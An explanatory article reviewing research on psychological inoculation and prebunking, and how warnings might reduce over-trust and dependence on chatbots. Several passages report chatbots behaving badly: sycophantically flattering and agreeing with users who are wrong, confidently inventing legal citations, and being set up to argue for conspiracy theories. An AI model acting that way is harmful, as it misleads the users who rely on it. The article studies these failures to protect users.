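# Prebunking and inoculation against over-trust in chatbots

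## Over-trust in chatbots and the theory of inoculation

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist an attempt to influence them by showing them a weakened form of it beforehand, together with a warning and a rebuttal. It is the main kind of prebunking, which covers any correction or warning given before people see misleading material. Psychologists have studied inoculation since 1961 and in recent years have tested it mostly against misinformation on social media.

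People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts and quarrels with their partners, and some treat them as friends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) cites US surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% used them for support and 16% for casual conversation. A message that users read before they start might make them less likely to follow bad advice or grow dependent, but it might also deter them from following good advice or have no effect.

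### Trust, reliance and dependence

Research on trust in machines is older than chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. People over-trust a chatbot when they believe it is more accurate, impartial or caring than it is. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot knows the tax rules as well as an accountant over-trusts it, even if they never ask it about tax.

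Over-reliance is an action. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Our taxpayer over-relies on the chatbot when they claim a deduction that it made up. Lawyers have done much the same in court. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented.

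Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, someone in a hurry may accept an answer they half doubt. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in following advice. Participants were in separate groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and within these groups the correlation was negative.

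Trust can also rise when the advice gets worse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor test of whether a warning has worked, and Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion from the experiments they reviewed.

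Emotional dependence is a need for the chatbot, so a person who cannot get to sleep without talking to a companion chatbot, and who has tried to stop, is dependent on it whether or not its answers are accurate. Researchers try to measure this with questionnaire items such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", which *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) takes from an existing scale. No factual error marks the point where comfort turns into dependence, so Nguyen and colleagues look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They found at least one behaviour of this kind in 63.2% of 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, but visible harm in only 10.5%, so the behaviours look more like warning signs than harms in themselves.

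Severe attachment seems to be rare, but the number of users is very large. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

Over-trust need not come from false beliefs. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the story of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt something like grief, and left. The user knew that the companion was not human, so a message that only corrected false beliefs would have had little to correct.

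### McGuire's vaccine

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the theory of inoculation in a series of papers in 1961. He assumed that people defend their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. This leaves them most exposed on beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. People are sure of these truisms but have never had to argue for them, and McGuire compared people in this position to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He reasoned that a weakened counterargument should prompt people to build defences for a belief, much as a weakened virus prompts the body to build defences against infection.

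McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested inoculation on 168 students, using four truisms about health. When students had read nothing about a belief, their agreement with it averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale. After they read a 600-word attack on the belief, agreement averaged 9.94. If they had first read a refutation of the two arguments used in the attack, agreement averaged 12.16. If the refutation had dealt with two other arguments, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no defence. Adding arguments in favour of the belief to this second type of refutation raised the average to about 11.25.

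Supporting arguments on their own raised agreement to 13.48 before any attack, the highest figure in the experiment, but it fell to 10.54 after an attack. A lesson that makes people more confident does not necessarily make them harder to mislead. McGuire had found broader protection in earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between the defence and the attack. He suggested that people need time to gather arguments of their own.

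Later researchers describe the treatment as a combination of threat and refutation in advance. Threat is the realisation that one's belief is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. Either an explicit forewarning or simply seeing a counterargument can produce it. Refutation in advance helps people defend the belief by giving them some weak counterarguments and the reasons why they fail. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, which applies the idea to habits rather than beliefs, cites research suggesting that the two components work better together. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that threat may work as a threshold, meaning that the message has to worry people enough to start them defending themselves, but extra worry may not increase their resistance.

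McGuire's basic finding has mostly held up. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen et al., 2023) repeated his first experiment with 679 Dutch students, leaving two to seven days between treatment and attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. The advantage over no treatment came mainly from one of the two topics, the importance of investing in education, where belief fell by 1.74 points among inoculated students and 3.04 among untreated ones. On antibiotics, where the study reused McGuire's original texts, the difference was too small to tell from chance.

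The students in McGuire's experiments had to read an authoritative-sounding text, and he thought it risky to generalise his results to cases where people choose the exposure or where the challenge comes from friends. Conversations with chatbots are usually voluntary and often friendly.

### Claims, techniques and games

Modern inoculation takes more forms than the essays McGuire used. A consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes inoculation against a claim from inoculation against a technique. A message against a claim might warn parents that they will hear that a vaccine causes autism, and explain why this is false. A message against a technique teaches people how something like emotional manipulation or a logical fallacy works,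 so that they can spot it on any topic.

Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive forms, people read a text or watch a video that gives them the counterarguments. In active forms, they produce their own, often in a game or a quiz. The best-known game is Bad News, which over a million people have played. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how players build a social media following by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques on the way, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Active forms are not clearly more effective. McGuire's first experiment had both reading and writing versions, and according to Fransen and colleagues the results were the same.

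Fransen and colleagues also doubt that technique training is the same as inoculation. McGuire's treatment strengthens a belief that a person already holds. Technique training helps people recognise manipulation, but they may still be influenced by it. Nobody can write a refutation in advance for every claim a chatbot might make, so general prebunking for chatbot users will have to be mostly about techniques, where the link to the original theory is weakest.

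### Telling discernment from suspicion

Suppose a reader sees 10 true headlines and 10 false ones, and believes 8 of the true and 5 of the false. Two training courses might each bring the number of false headlines believed down to 3.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Difference | Correct judgements out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| After course A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
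| After course B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Course A improves discernment, the ability to tell true from false, while Course B only makes the reader more suspicious of everything. The two courses would score equally well in a study that tested readers only on false headlines.

The plain difference in the table is a rough measure because it can change when people have only become more or less suspicious. Many researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which compares how many true and how many false items people accept at each level of a rating scale. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, applied it to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants.

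Researchers disagree about whether some extra suspicion is bad. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that reputable outlets also sensationalise, so a little more doubt about a slanted but mostly true headline may be healthy. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that most of the news people see is true, and that an intervention that lowers belief in true and false news alike would probably do more harm than good if millions of people took it.

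To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert their results to an effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A variant, g, corrects for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a course that raises the average by 2 points has d = 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course does better than about 58% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

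In Fransen and colleagues' replication, the advantage of inoculation over no treatment was about d = 0.42, which means the average inoculated participant would do better than about 66% of untreated participants. Effects on misinformation can be smaller. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, found d = 0.18 for sharing discernment, which is how far people prefer sharing true items to sharing false ones. The meaning of an effect size also depends on the outcome measured. A large d for disbelief in false headlines might reflect only a general suspicion that extends to true headlines.

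### Why chatbots may be a harder case

Because chatbots are usually right, a more suspicious user can end up rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a user who accepts answers at the rates in the table accepts 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones before training, and 54 right answers and 3 wrong ones after course B. The user therefore loses 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. The remaining errors are also hard to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts.

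Unlike a false headline, a chatbot adapts to each user. It can answer objections, and it may be sycophantic, tending to agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of the worrying cases, users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Yet users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which suggests that such conversations may not feel wrong at the time.

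Often, nobody is trying to manipulate the user. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues explain that such ratings can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy, even if nobody intends it. People can also set a chatbot up to mislead, as the conspiracy experiments did. The threat that McGuire's theory calls for is easiest to produce when there is an attacker to point to, and a warning that "people may try to manipulate you" doesn't describe a flattering chatbot well. It also isn't clear what belief the user would be defending. McGuire's students already believed in brushing their teeth, whereas people often go to a chatbot because they have no view yet.

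### Four kinds of message for chatbot users

The simplest intervention is a disclosure label, which only notifies users that they are talking to an AI. A warning of error adds that the chatbot can make mistakes. Fransen and colleagues trace research on both disclosures and warning labels back to inoculation theory, but these messages include little of the original treatment. A disclosure label contains no refutation, and it is hardly a threat to someone who opened the app to talk to an AI. A warning of error forewarns users but contains no rebuttal, so it doesn't help them find the mistake. *Immunizing with information* used inoculation messages about chatbots' failures in 2021.

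A tactic warning describes a way a chatbot may sway the user, such as flattery or one-sided evidence. For example, it might tell users that chatbots tend to side with whoever is typing, so their praise for a plan is weak evidence that the plan is good. This is the closest of the four to inoculation against a technique, since it can contain a threat and a rebuttal.

A mechanism explanation teaches people that a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, that further training shapes its answers, and that it can therefore produce a plausible citation to a case that never existed. This gives people material for many rebuttals, but it may not worry them enough to use it. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* distinguishes inoculation from literacy training on this basis. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes bringing the theory into AI literacy and having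 learners experience AI failures for themselves as well as read about them.

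## How well inoculation works against misinformation

The closest evidence on tactic warnings comes from short videos and games that teach people to recognise manipulation in the news.

### Videos in advertising slots

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, each about one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating or personal attacks. Each video warned viewers that someone might try to mislead them, explained what was wrong with the technique and then showed a harmless example. The one on incoherent arguments used a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept the examples fictional and non-political so that viewers wouldn't see the videos as partisan.

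After six laboratory studies with 6,464 participants, the team ran two of the videos as YouTube ads aimed at people who watched US political news. Within 24 hours, viewers answered a quiz question about the technique. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than a control group. Google later showed these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

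A newer trial tested inoculation on Instagram, where people scroll quickly and pay less attention. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed a 19-second advert to 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. The advert warned about emotional manipulation and gave a made-up example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, a poll asked users to identify the manipulation in a headline. In the treatment group, 59.6% of the 403 people who answered were right, compared with 38.2% of 403 in the control group. The gap was about the same in a second poll five months later.

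This is a big gain for 19 seconds, and the advert cost only $8.25 per thousand views. However, the design probably exaggerates the effect. The poll had one question with two answers, so the treatment group scored only 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could enter the treatment group. The researchers also had to target 188,137 control users to get their 403 answers, but only 45,285 treated users. Treated users were therefore about four times as likely to respond, perhaps because they were already more interested in the subject.

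The poll also included no ordinary headline for comparison, so it can't separate discernment from suspicion.

### More discerning or more suspicious?

Signal detection theory was designed for this kind of problem. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static.

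For news, the simplest version starts with the share of true headlines that a reader accepts and the share of false ones. Each share becomes a z-score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. Discernment is the score for true headlines minus the score for false ones. Suspicion is the average of the two scores with the sign reversed, so it rises when the reader accepts fewer headlines of both kinds.

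The reader in the earlier table accepted 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, which gives a discernment of 0.84 and a suspicion of −0.42. Course A raises discernment to 1.37. Course B lowers it slightly, to 0.78, and raises suspicion to 0.14.

With a rating scale, researchers can plot the results for each level of the scale as a curve. People who become more suspicious move along the same curve, but becoming more discerning moves them to a higher one.

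In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this method to existing data on Bad News, the game in which players spread misinformation themselves. Earlier papers had compared average ratings and reported that players trusted false headlines less after the game. The reanalysis found that in most of the studies players had become more suspicious of all headlines and no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues, a team that includes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, list these results together with newer ones. The table gives five of them, with the change from before to after the game shown as an effect size.

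| Test of Bad News | Participants | Change in discernment (d) | Change in suspicion (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Paid online volunteers, 2020 | 198, including a control group | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
| Online sample, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.37 |
| Adults recruited from Indian universities, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Online sample, 2024, with feedback exercises | 882 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

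The gains in the first and fourth rows are doubtful. In 2019 the true headlines were so well known that their ratings were already near the top of the scale, which distorts the comparison. In the Indian study everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discernment or suspicion. Their study was large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.30 reliably, so it is evidence against a gain as big as the original 0.45, but it can't rule out a gain of 0.1 or 0.2.

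The last row is more encouraging. Players who did exercises with feedback as well as the game became more discerning and slightly less suspicious. Two other experiments with feedback found smaller gains of about 0.06.

The developers of inoculation games and videos have since answered the objection with a larger analysis. Simchon and colleagues pooled their 33 experiments, whereas the critics' first reanalysis had covered only eight studies by Stafford's count. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and that neither made people generally more suspicious.

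Stafford became more confident in inoculation after this, but he notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those 33 studies share a flaw, their number doesn't help. For example, the false headlines might have had unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. He also points to experiments published in 2024 by an independent team, Hoes and colleagues, in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

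A second pooled analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, contradicts the first. It combined data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments. Inoculation didn't improve discernment, and it made people more inclined to call things false. Paying people for correct answers did improve discernment, without making them more suspicious. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people given an inoculation about accuracy judged one of four types of climate statement slightly better, by about 0.11 standard deviations, but did no better on the other three.

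The objection therefore seems right about the original Bad News, but inoculation in general seems able to do more than make people suspicious. It is less clear whether the gains extend beyond the kind of test material the developers use.

Extra suspicion matters more because people are not, on average, too gullible to start with. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of how people judge news, found that people could tell true news from false and erred towards doubt. There is more to gain from getting people to believe true news than from getting them to reject more false news.

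### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as misinformation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, by van der Linden and colleagues, identifies it by signs of manipulation, whether or not a fact-checker has ruled on the claim. One of its examples is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically true, but it suggested, without evidence at the time, that the vaccine had killed him. Teaching people to notice manipulation should help with headlines like this one, but it may not help with false claims made in a neutral tone, and it could make people doubt true claims made in an emotional tone.

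*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) describes five studies with 7,286 participants that tested spotting manipulation separately from judging truth. The studies used headlines based on real true and false news, and varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative. People who watched a video about emotional manipulation became better at spotting it, as in earlier research, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

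Viewers did get better at judging whether headlines were true when the video came with an accuracy prompt, a message that gets people to think about accuracy. They improved by believing more of the true headlines, which is where Pfänder and Altay see the most room for improvement.

The same gap could occur with chatbots. Someone who has learned to notice flattery may notice it more often but still not know whether the advice is good. Noticing flattery also doesn't help with a fabricated legal citation, which contains none. A warning about tactics like flattery should probably also remind users to check whether the answer is correct.

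People also have to apply the lesson without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), which reports four experiments with 3,832 participants. Participants scrolled through a mock feed and could like or share posts. Partway through, some watched the emotional-language video from the YouTube experiment, and the rest watched a video on an unrelated topic, such as bananas or freezer burn.

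In the two experiments with real tweets, the video had no effect on how often people liked or shared emotional posts. The third experiment used posts that researchers had written to illustrate several kinds of manipulation, and again sharing didn't change. Sharing fell only in the fourth experiment, where all the manipulative posts used emotional language, and the effect was small (d = 0.16).

The experiments with real tweets are a slightly unfair test, because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, so someone who understood the video perfectly might still share one. This doesn't excuse the result for the third feed, because the researchers wrote those posts to be manipulative. Participants also saw them right after the video, when they should have remembered the lesson best.

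McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result with 2,430 people in the UK. On a simulated platform, inoculation reduced participants' engagement with real misinformation posts more than tags marking posts as false did. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier simulations showed only one post at a time, making it obvious which post to judge.

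A chatbot conversation falls between these set-ups. Users see one answer at a time, without a distracting feed, but they are usually thinking about their own problem rather than how the chatbot is talking to them. Asking participants in an experiment whether a reply is flattering them will probably make a warning look more useful than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

### The warning and the facts

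In McGuire's theory, the warning is meant to worry people enough that they defend themselves. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested whether the warning has any effect. Their three experiments dealt with false claims of voter fraud, so they tested inoculation against specific claims rather than manipulation techniques.

The first took place just before the 2022 US midterms, with 3,772 participants. One group read an article headed "Beware of False Rumors You May Hear about the 2022 Election", followed by four short pieces on how officials protect postal ballots, guard drop boxes, certify voting machines and maintain voter lists. Another group read about prominent Republicans who had confirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020. A control group read about topics such as cooking sauces and hiking.

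In the control group, 71.8% said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 75.4% after the prebunk and 76.1% after the Republican statements. Among Republican participants, the prebunk raised this share from 32.5% to 38.5%, and the Republican statements raised it to 43.8%. In a parallel experiment with 2,949 Brazilians, the prebunk increased confidence in elections more than did statements from election observers and allies of the losing candidate, Jair Bolsonaro.

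The third experiment, in the US in January 2023, isolated the effect of the warning. Some participants read the prebunk with its usual warning that politically motivated groups were spreading misleading claims, and others read the same facts without it. The version without the warning increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. With the warning, these effects were not statistically significant.

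The difference between the two versions was too small to tell from chance, so it doesn't show that the warning did harm. The safer conclusion is that the warning didn't noticeably help. Carey and colleagues credit the new information about how elections work. They argue that people treat a statement about who won as partisan and are more open to a description of how officials check the ballots.

This result may not apply to inoculation in general. Many participants had been hearing claims about stolen elections for years, so they may have learned nothing new from the warning. A warning might matter more to people who don't yet know they have anything to watch out for, including some chatbot users. Still, the result is a reason to put useful facts into a message for chatbot users rather than rely on an alarming tone.

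### A briefing on the persuasion playbook

Basing technique training on the tactics that false claims use most often can make it more informative. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, studied 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. A language model labelled the persuasion tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted these tactics into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fear and fabricated information.

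The researchers turned these findings into a briefing and added a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false. They then assigned 749 US adults to one of five groups, which received the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. People who learned the strategies also practised on three claims and got feedback. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, of which 7 were true and 13 were false claims written by AI.

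Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale (d = 0.15), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With five groups of about 150 people, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.3 or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The result for suspicion was much clearer, as average belief in true claims was almost identical across the five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09.

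The briefing helped more with unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points on familiar ones. People who don't know a subject well enough to judge a claim by its content have little to go on except how someone is trying to persuade them. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so this is one of the more hopeful results for warning people about persuasion tactics. The interval is wide, though, and the true effect could be close to zero.

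Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models simulating US adults. In one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing on strategies without the reminder lowered belief in true claims and shrank the gap between belief in true and false claims from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. The human participants didn't become more cynical with or without the reminder, but it adds only a sentence and guards against an obvious risk of tactic training, which is that people will doubt true claims too.

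### What size of effect to expect from a chatbot message

Average effects are more encouraging in studies that tested only misleading content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that inoculation reduced how credible people found such content by d = 0.35 and their willingness to share it by d = 0.23. Some of that reduction could come from suspicion of content in general.

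Estimates for discernment are lower and less certain. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found an effect of d = 0.18 on sharing discernment, but only 8 of the studies contributed to that estimate, and 35 of the 42 measured people immediately after the treatment. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) also raises "serious concerns" about how the meta-analysis was carried out. The individual experiments found similar effects of 0.11 for one type of climate statement, 0.15 for the playbook briefing and 0.16 for sharing in Wang and colleagues' simplest feed. Wang and colleagues found no reliable effect in their more realistic feeds.

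If these results carried over to chatbots, a reasonable guess is that a short message would improve discernment by d = 0.1 to 0.2 soon after people read it. The effect might be larger on unfamiliar topics, where the playbook study's gain of 0.42 points would be roughly d = 0.27 if scores on those claims varied as much as scores overall. The effect could also be zero when nothing in the conversation reminds people of the message. Tests in which people have to name the tactic will probably show a larger effect, as the Instagram poll did.

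If half of users would accept a particular wrong answer, an effect of d = 0.15 would lower that share to about 44%. The user in the earlier example, who gets 10 wrong answers in every 100 and accepts 5 of them, would then accept about 4.4. If the message worked only by making the user more suspicious, the same shift would apply to right answers, and the user would accept 68 instead of 72. The user would therefore reject about four more right answers to avoid accepting about 0.6 of a wrong one.

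An effect this small is also hard to detect. An experiment that compares a message with no message needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.15. A smaller trial that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

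## How fast inoculation wears off

Most inoculation experiments test people within minutes of the treatment, but someone who reads a warning about chatbots may keep using them for years. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for about a month in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). They ran five experiments with 11,759 people in the US and published their hypotheses in advance. The treatment was a text in one experiment, the game Bad News in another and a short video in the other three.

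### Text, game and video over a month

The text experiment, with 1,825 participants, used a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree on whether humans are causing global warming. Participants first read an inoculation message or did a word-sorting task. They then read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. Separate groups did this second part on the same day as the first, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, so that nobody could practise on an earlier test.

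Among people tested on the same day, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5% in the control group. In the inoculated group, the estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%, close to the correct answer of 97%.

In the game experiment, 674 people rated how reliable they found misleading posts. The video experiments measured discernment, or how well people could tell news stories written in a manipulative way from those written neutrally. In the last of these experiments, 2,220 people rated posts right after a 30-second video and again 29 days later.

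The table shows effect sizes (d) compared with a control group, with the share of the initial effect in brackets. Some groups also received a booster (a reminder) after 8 or 9 days.

| Format | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.739 | 0.384 (52%) | 0.281 (38%) | 0.475 (64%) |
| Game | 0.779 | 0.244 (31%, could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
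| Video, with a test straight afterwards | 0.295 | Not measured | 0.230 (78%) | 0.250 to 0.440, depending on the booster |

The text treatment included a message about the scientific consensus, and the test asked people to estimate that consensus as a percentage, so some of the text's month-long effect may have come from people remembering a number. A warning about flattery gives people no number to remember, and they have to recognise the flattery in a new conversation.

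The game's effect seems to fade fastest, but the evidence is weak. So many people dropped out that the groups averaged 135 instead of the planned 220. The 95% confidence interval for the game's effect after nine days runs from −0.01 to 0.50, which includes the text's effect of 0.384.

### A rough half-life

If an effect fades exponentially, it loses the same fraction of its remaining strength every day. It then has a constant half-life, the time it takes to halve:

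half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(d₀ / dₜ)

Here d₀ is the initial effect and dₜ is the effect t days later. The text's effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in 8 days, so its half-life was about 8.5 days (8 × 0.693 / 0.655).

At that rate, the effect would have fallen to 0.07 by day 29. The researchers measured 0.281, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.47. The fall from day 8 to day 29 implies a much longer half-life of about 47 days. The effect therefore seems to have dropped quickly in the first week and then levelled off.

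Maertens and colleagues describe the decay as comparable to an exponential forgetting curve. Their data don't rule out a constant half-life, since one of about 19 days would just fit within the margins of error at both follow-ups. Three time points are too few to determine the shape of the curve, and 8.5 days is best read as a rough figure for the first week. The data also show no sign that protection grows in the days after treatment, which McGuire thought might happen.

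If a message to chatbot users started with an effect of d = 0.15 and faded as the text's effect did, the effect would be about d = 0.08 after eight days. An experiment would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, compared with about 700 on the first day. A follow-up of ordinary size would probably miss the effect even if half of it remained.

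### A test that works as a booster

The 78% for the video is probably too high for ordinary viewers, because everyone in that experiment had rated posts right after watching. Maertens and colleagues say a video's effect can last a month, but also that it was no longer statistically significant within two weeks without a booster. The immediate test probably explains the difference, since they list it among the boosters that worked. In an earlier video experiment, they tested separate groups on the first day and two weeks later, so the second group had no practice.

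In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested whether inoculation lasts longer when people take a test straight after it. In their first experiment, with 503 people, some participants rated social media posts straight after watching an inoculation video. Two days later, they were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416). People who had watched the video but hadn't rated posts straight after it were no better than the control group (d = 0.010). A second experiment, with 673 people, had similar results using a game instead of a video.

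*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) compared people who played Bad News with people who played Tetris. In an experiment with 151 people who rated headlines at regular intervals, the effect lasted at least three months. In another with 194 people and no regular tests, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. A third experiment found no evidence that people were simply memorising their answers.

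Few people take a test after reading a warning in a chatbot app, so the results without a test are a better guide to how long such a warning would work. They suggest that the effect of a lesson about manipulation techniques can disappear within two days. A few practice questions after the warning might prevent this. For example, users could read two replies to the same business plan and pick the one that flatters the plan's author.

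The Instagram advert seems to be an exception, because its effect hadn't shrunk after five months. At that point, 66.4% of treated users and 44.0% of control users answered the poll correctly. Practice on the first poll can't explain this, because only about 1% of treated users had answered it. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because a single technique is easier to remember than several.

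But treated users again responded at a higher rate than control users. If part of the gap reflects treated respondents' existing interest in the subject rather than the advert, that part would not be expected to fade.

### Memory or motivation

Maertens and colleagues compare three explanations for why inoculation fades. The first, following McGuire's theory, is that people lose the motivation to defend themselves. The second is that they forget what they learned. The third is that motivation helps people learn the lesson, but how long the protection lasts depends mainly on memory.

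The researchers settle on the third explanation, which they call the memory-motivation model. They gave participants a 12-question test on the content of the treatment and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. This correlation doesn't show that memory causes resistance, because attentive people may both remember more of a video and judge posts more carefully.

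Boosters are a better test, because the researchers decided at random who received them. In the text experiment, the booster was the same message again. For the game, the team built a five-minute version in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them in a new scenario. In the last video experiment, people saw one of three boosters:

- the original video again;
- a threat booster, with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content, but no explanation of how the manipulation works;
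- a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the warning or the music.

The memory booster worked best. Twenty days after people saw it, the effect was 0.440, higher than the initial 0.295 and almost twice the 0.230 among people who got no booster. The threat booster (0.258) and the repeated video (0.250) were barely better than no booster. For the text, the effect at 29 days was 0.475 among people who read it again and 0.281 among those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The game booster improved memory of the game but had no clear effect on how people rated posts.

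These results support the memory account less firmly than they first seem to. The threat booster didn't make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the experiment doesn't show whether a booster that did motivate them would have helped. It is also unclear why the repeated video improved scores on the memory test slightly more than the memory booster did (d = 0.33 compared with 0.27) but improved discernment much less. One possible reason is that the test included questions about details, such as which example the video had used. Watching the same video twice helps people remember those details, whereas a second explanation may help them understand the principle.

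Reminders for chatbot users should explain again what to look for, since repeating that chatbots can mislead people is unlikely to be enough. This fits with Carey and colleagues' election experiment, in which adding the warning to the facts had no noticeable benefit.

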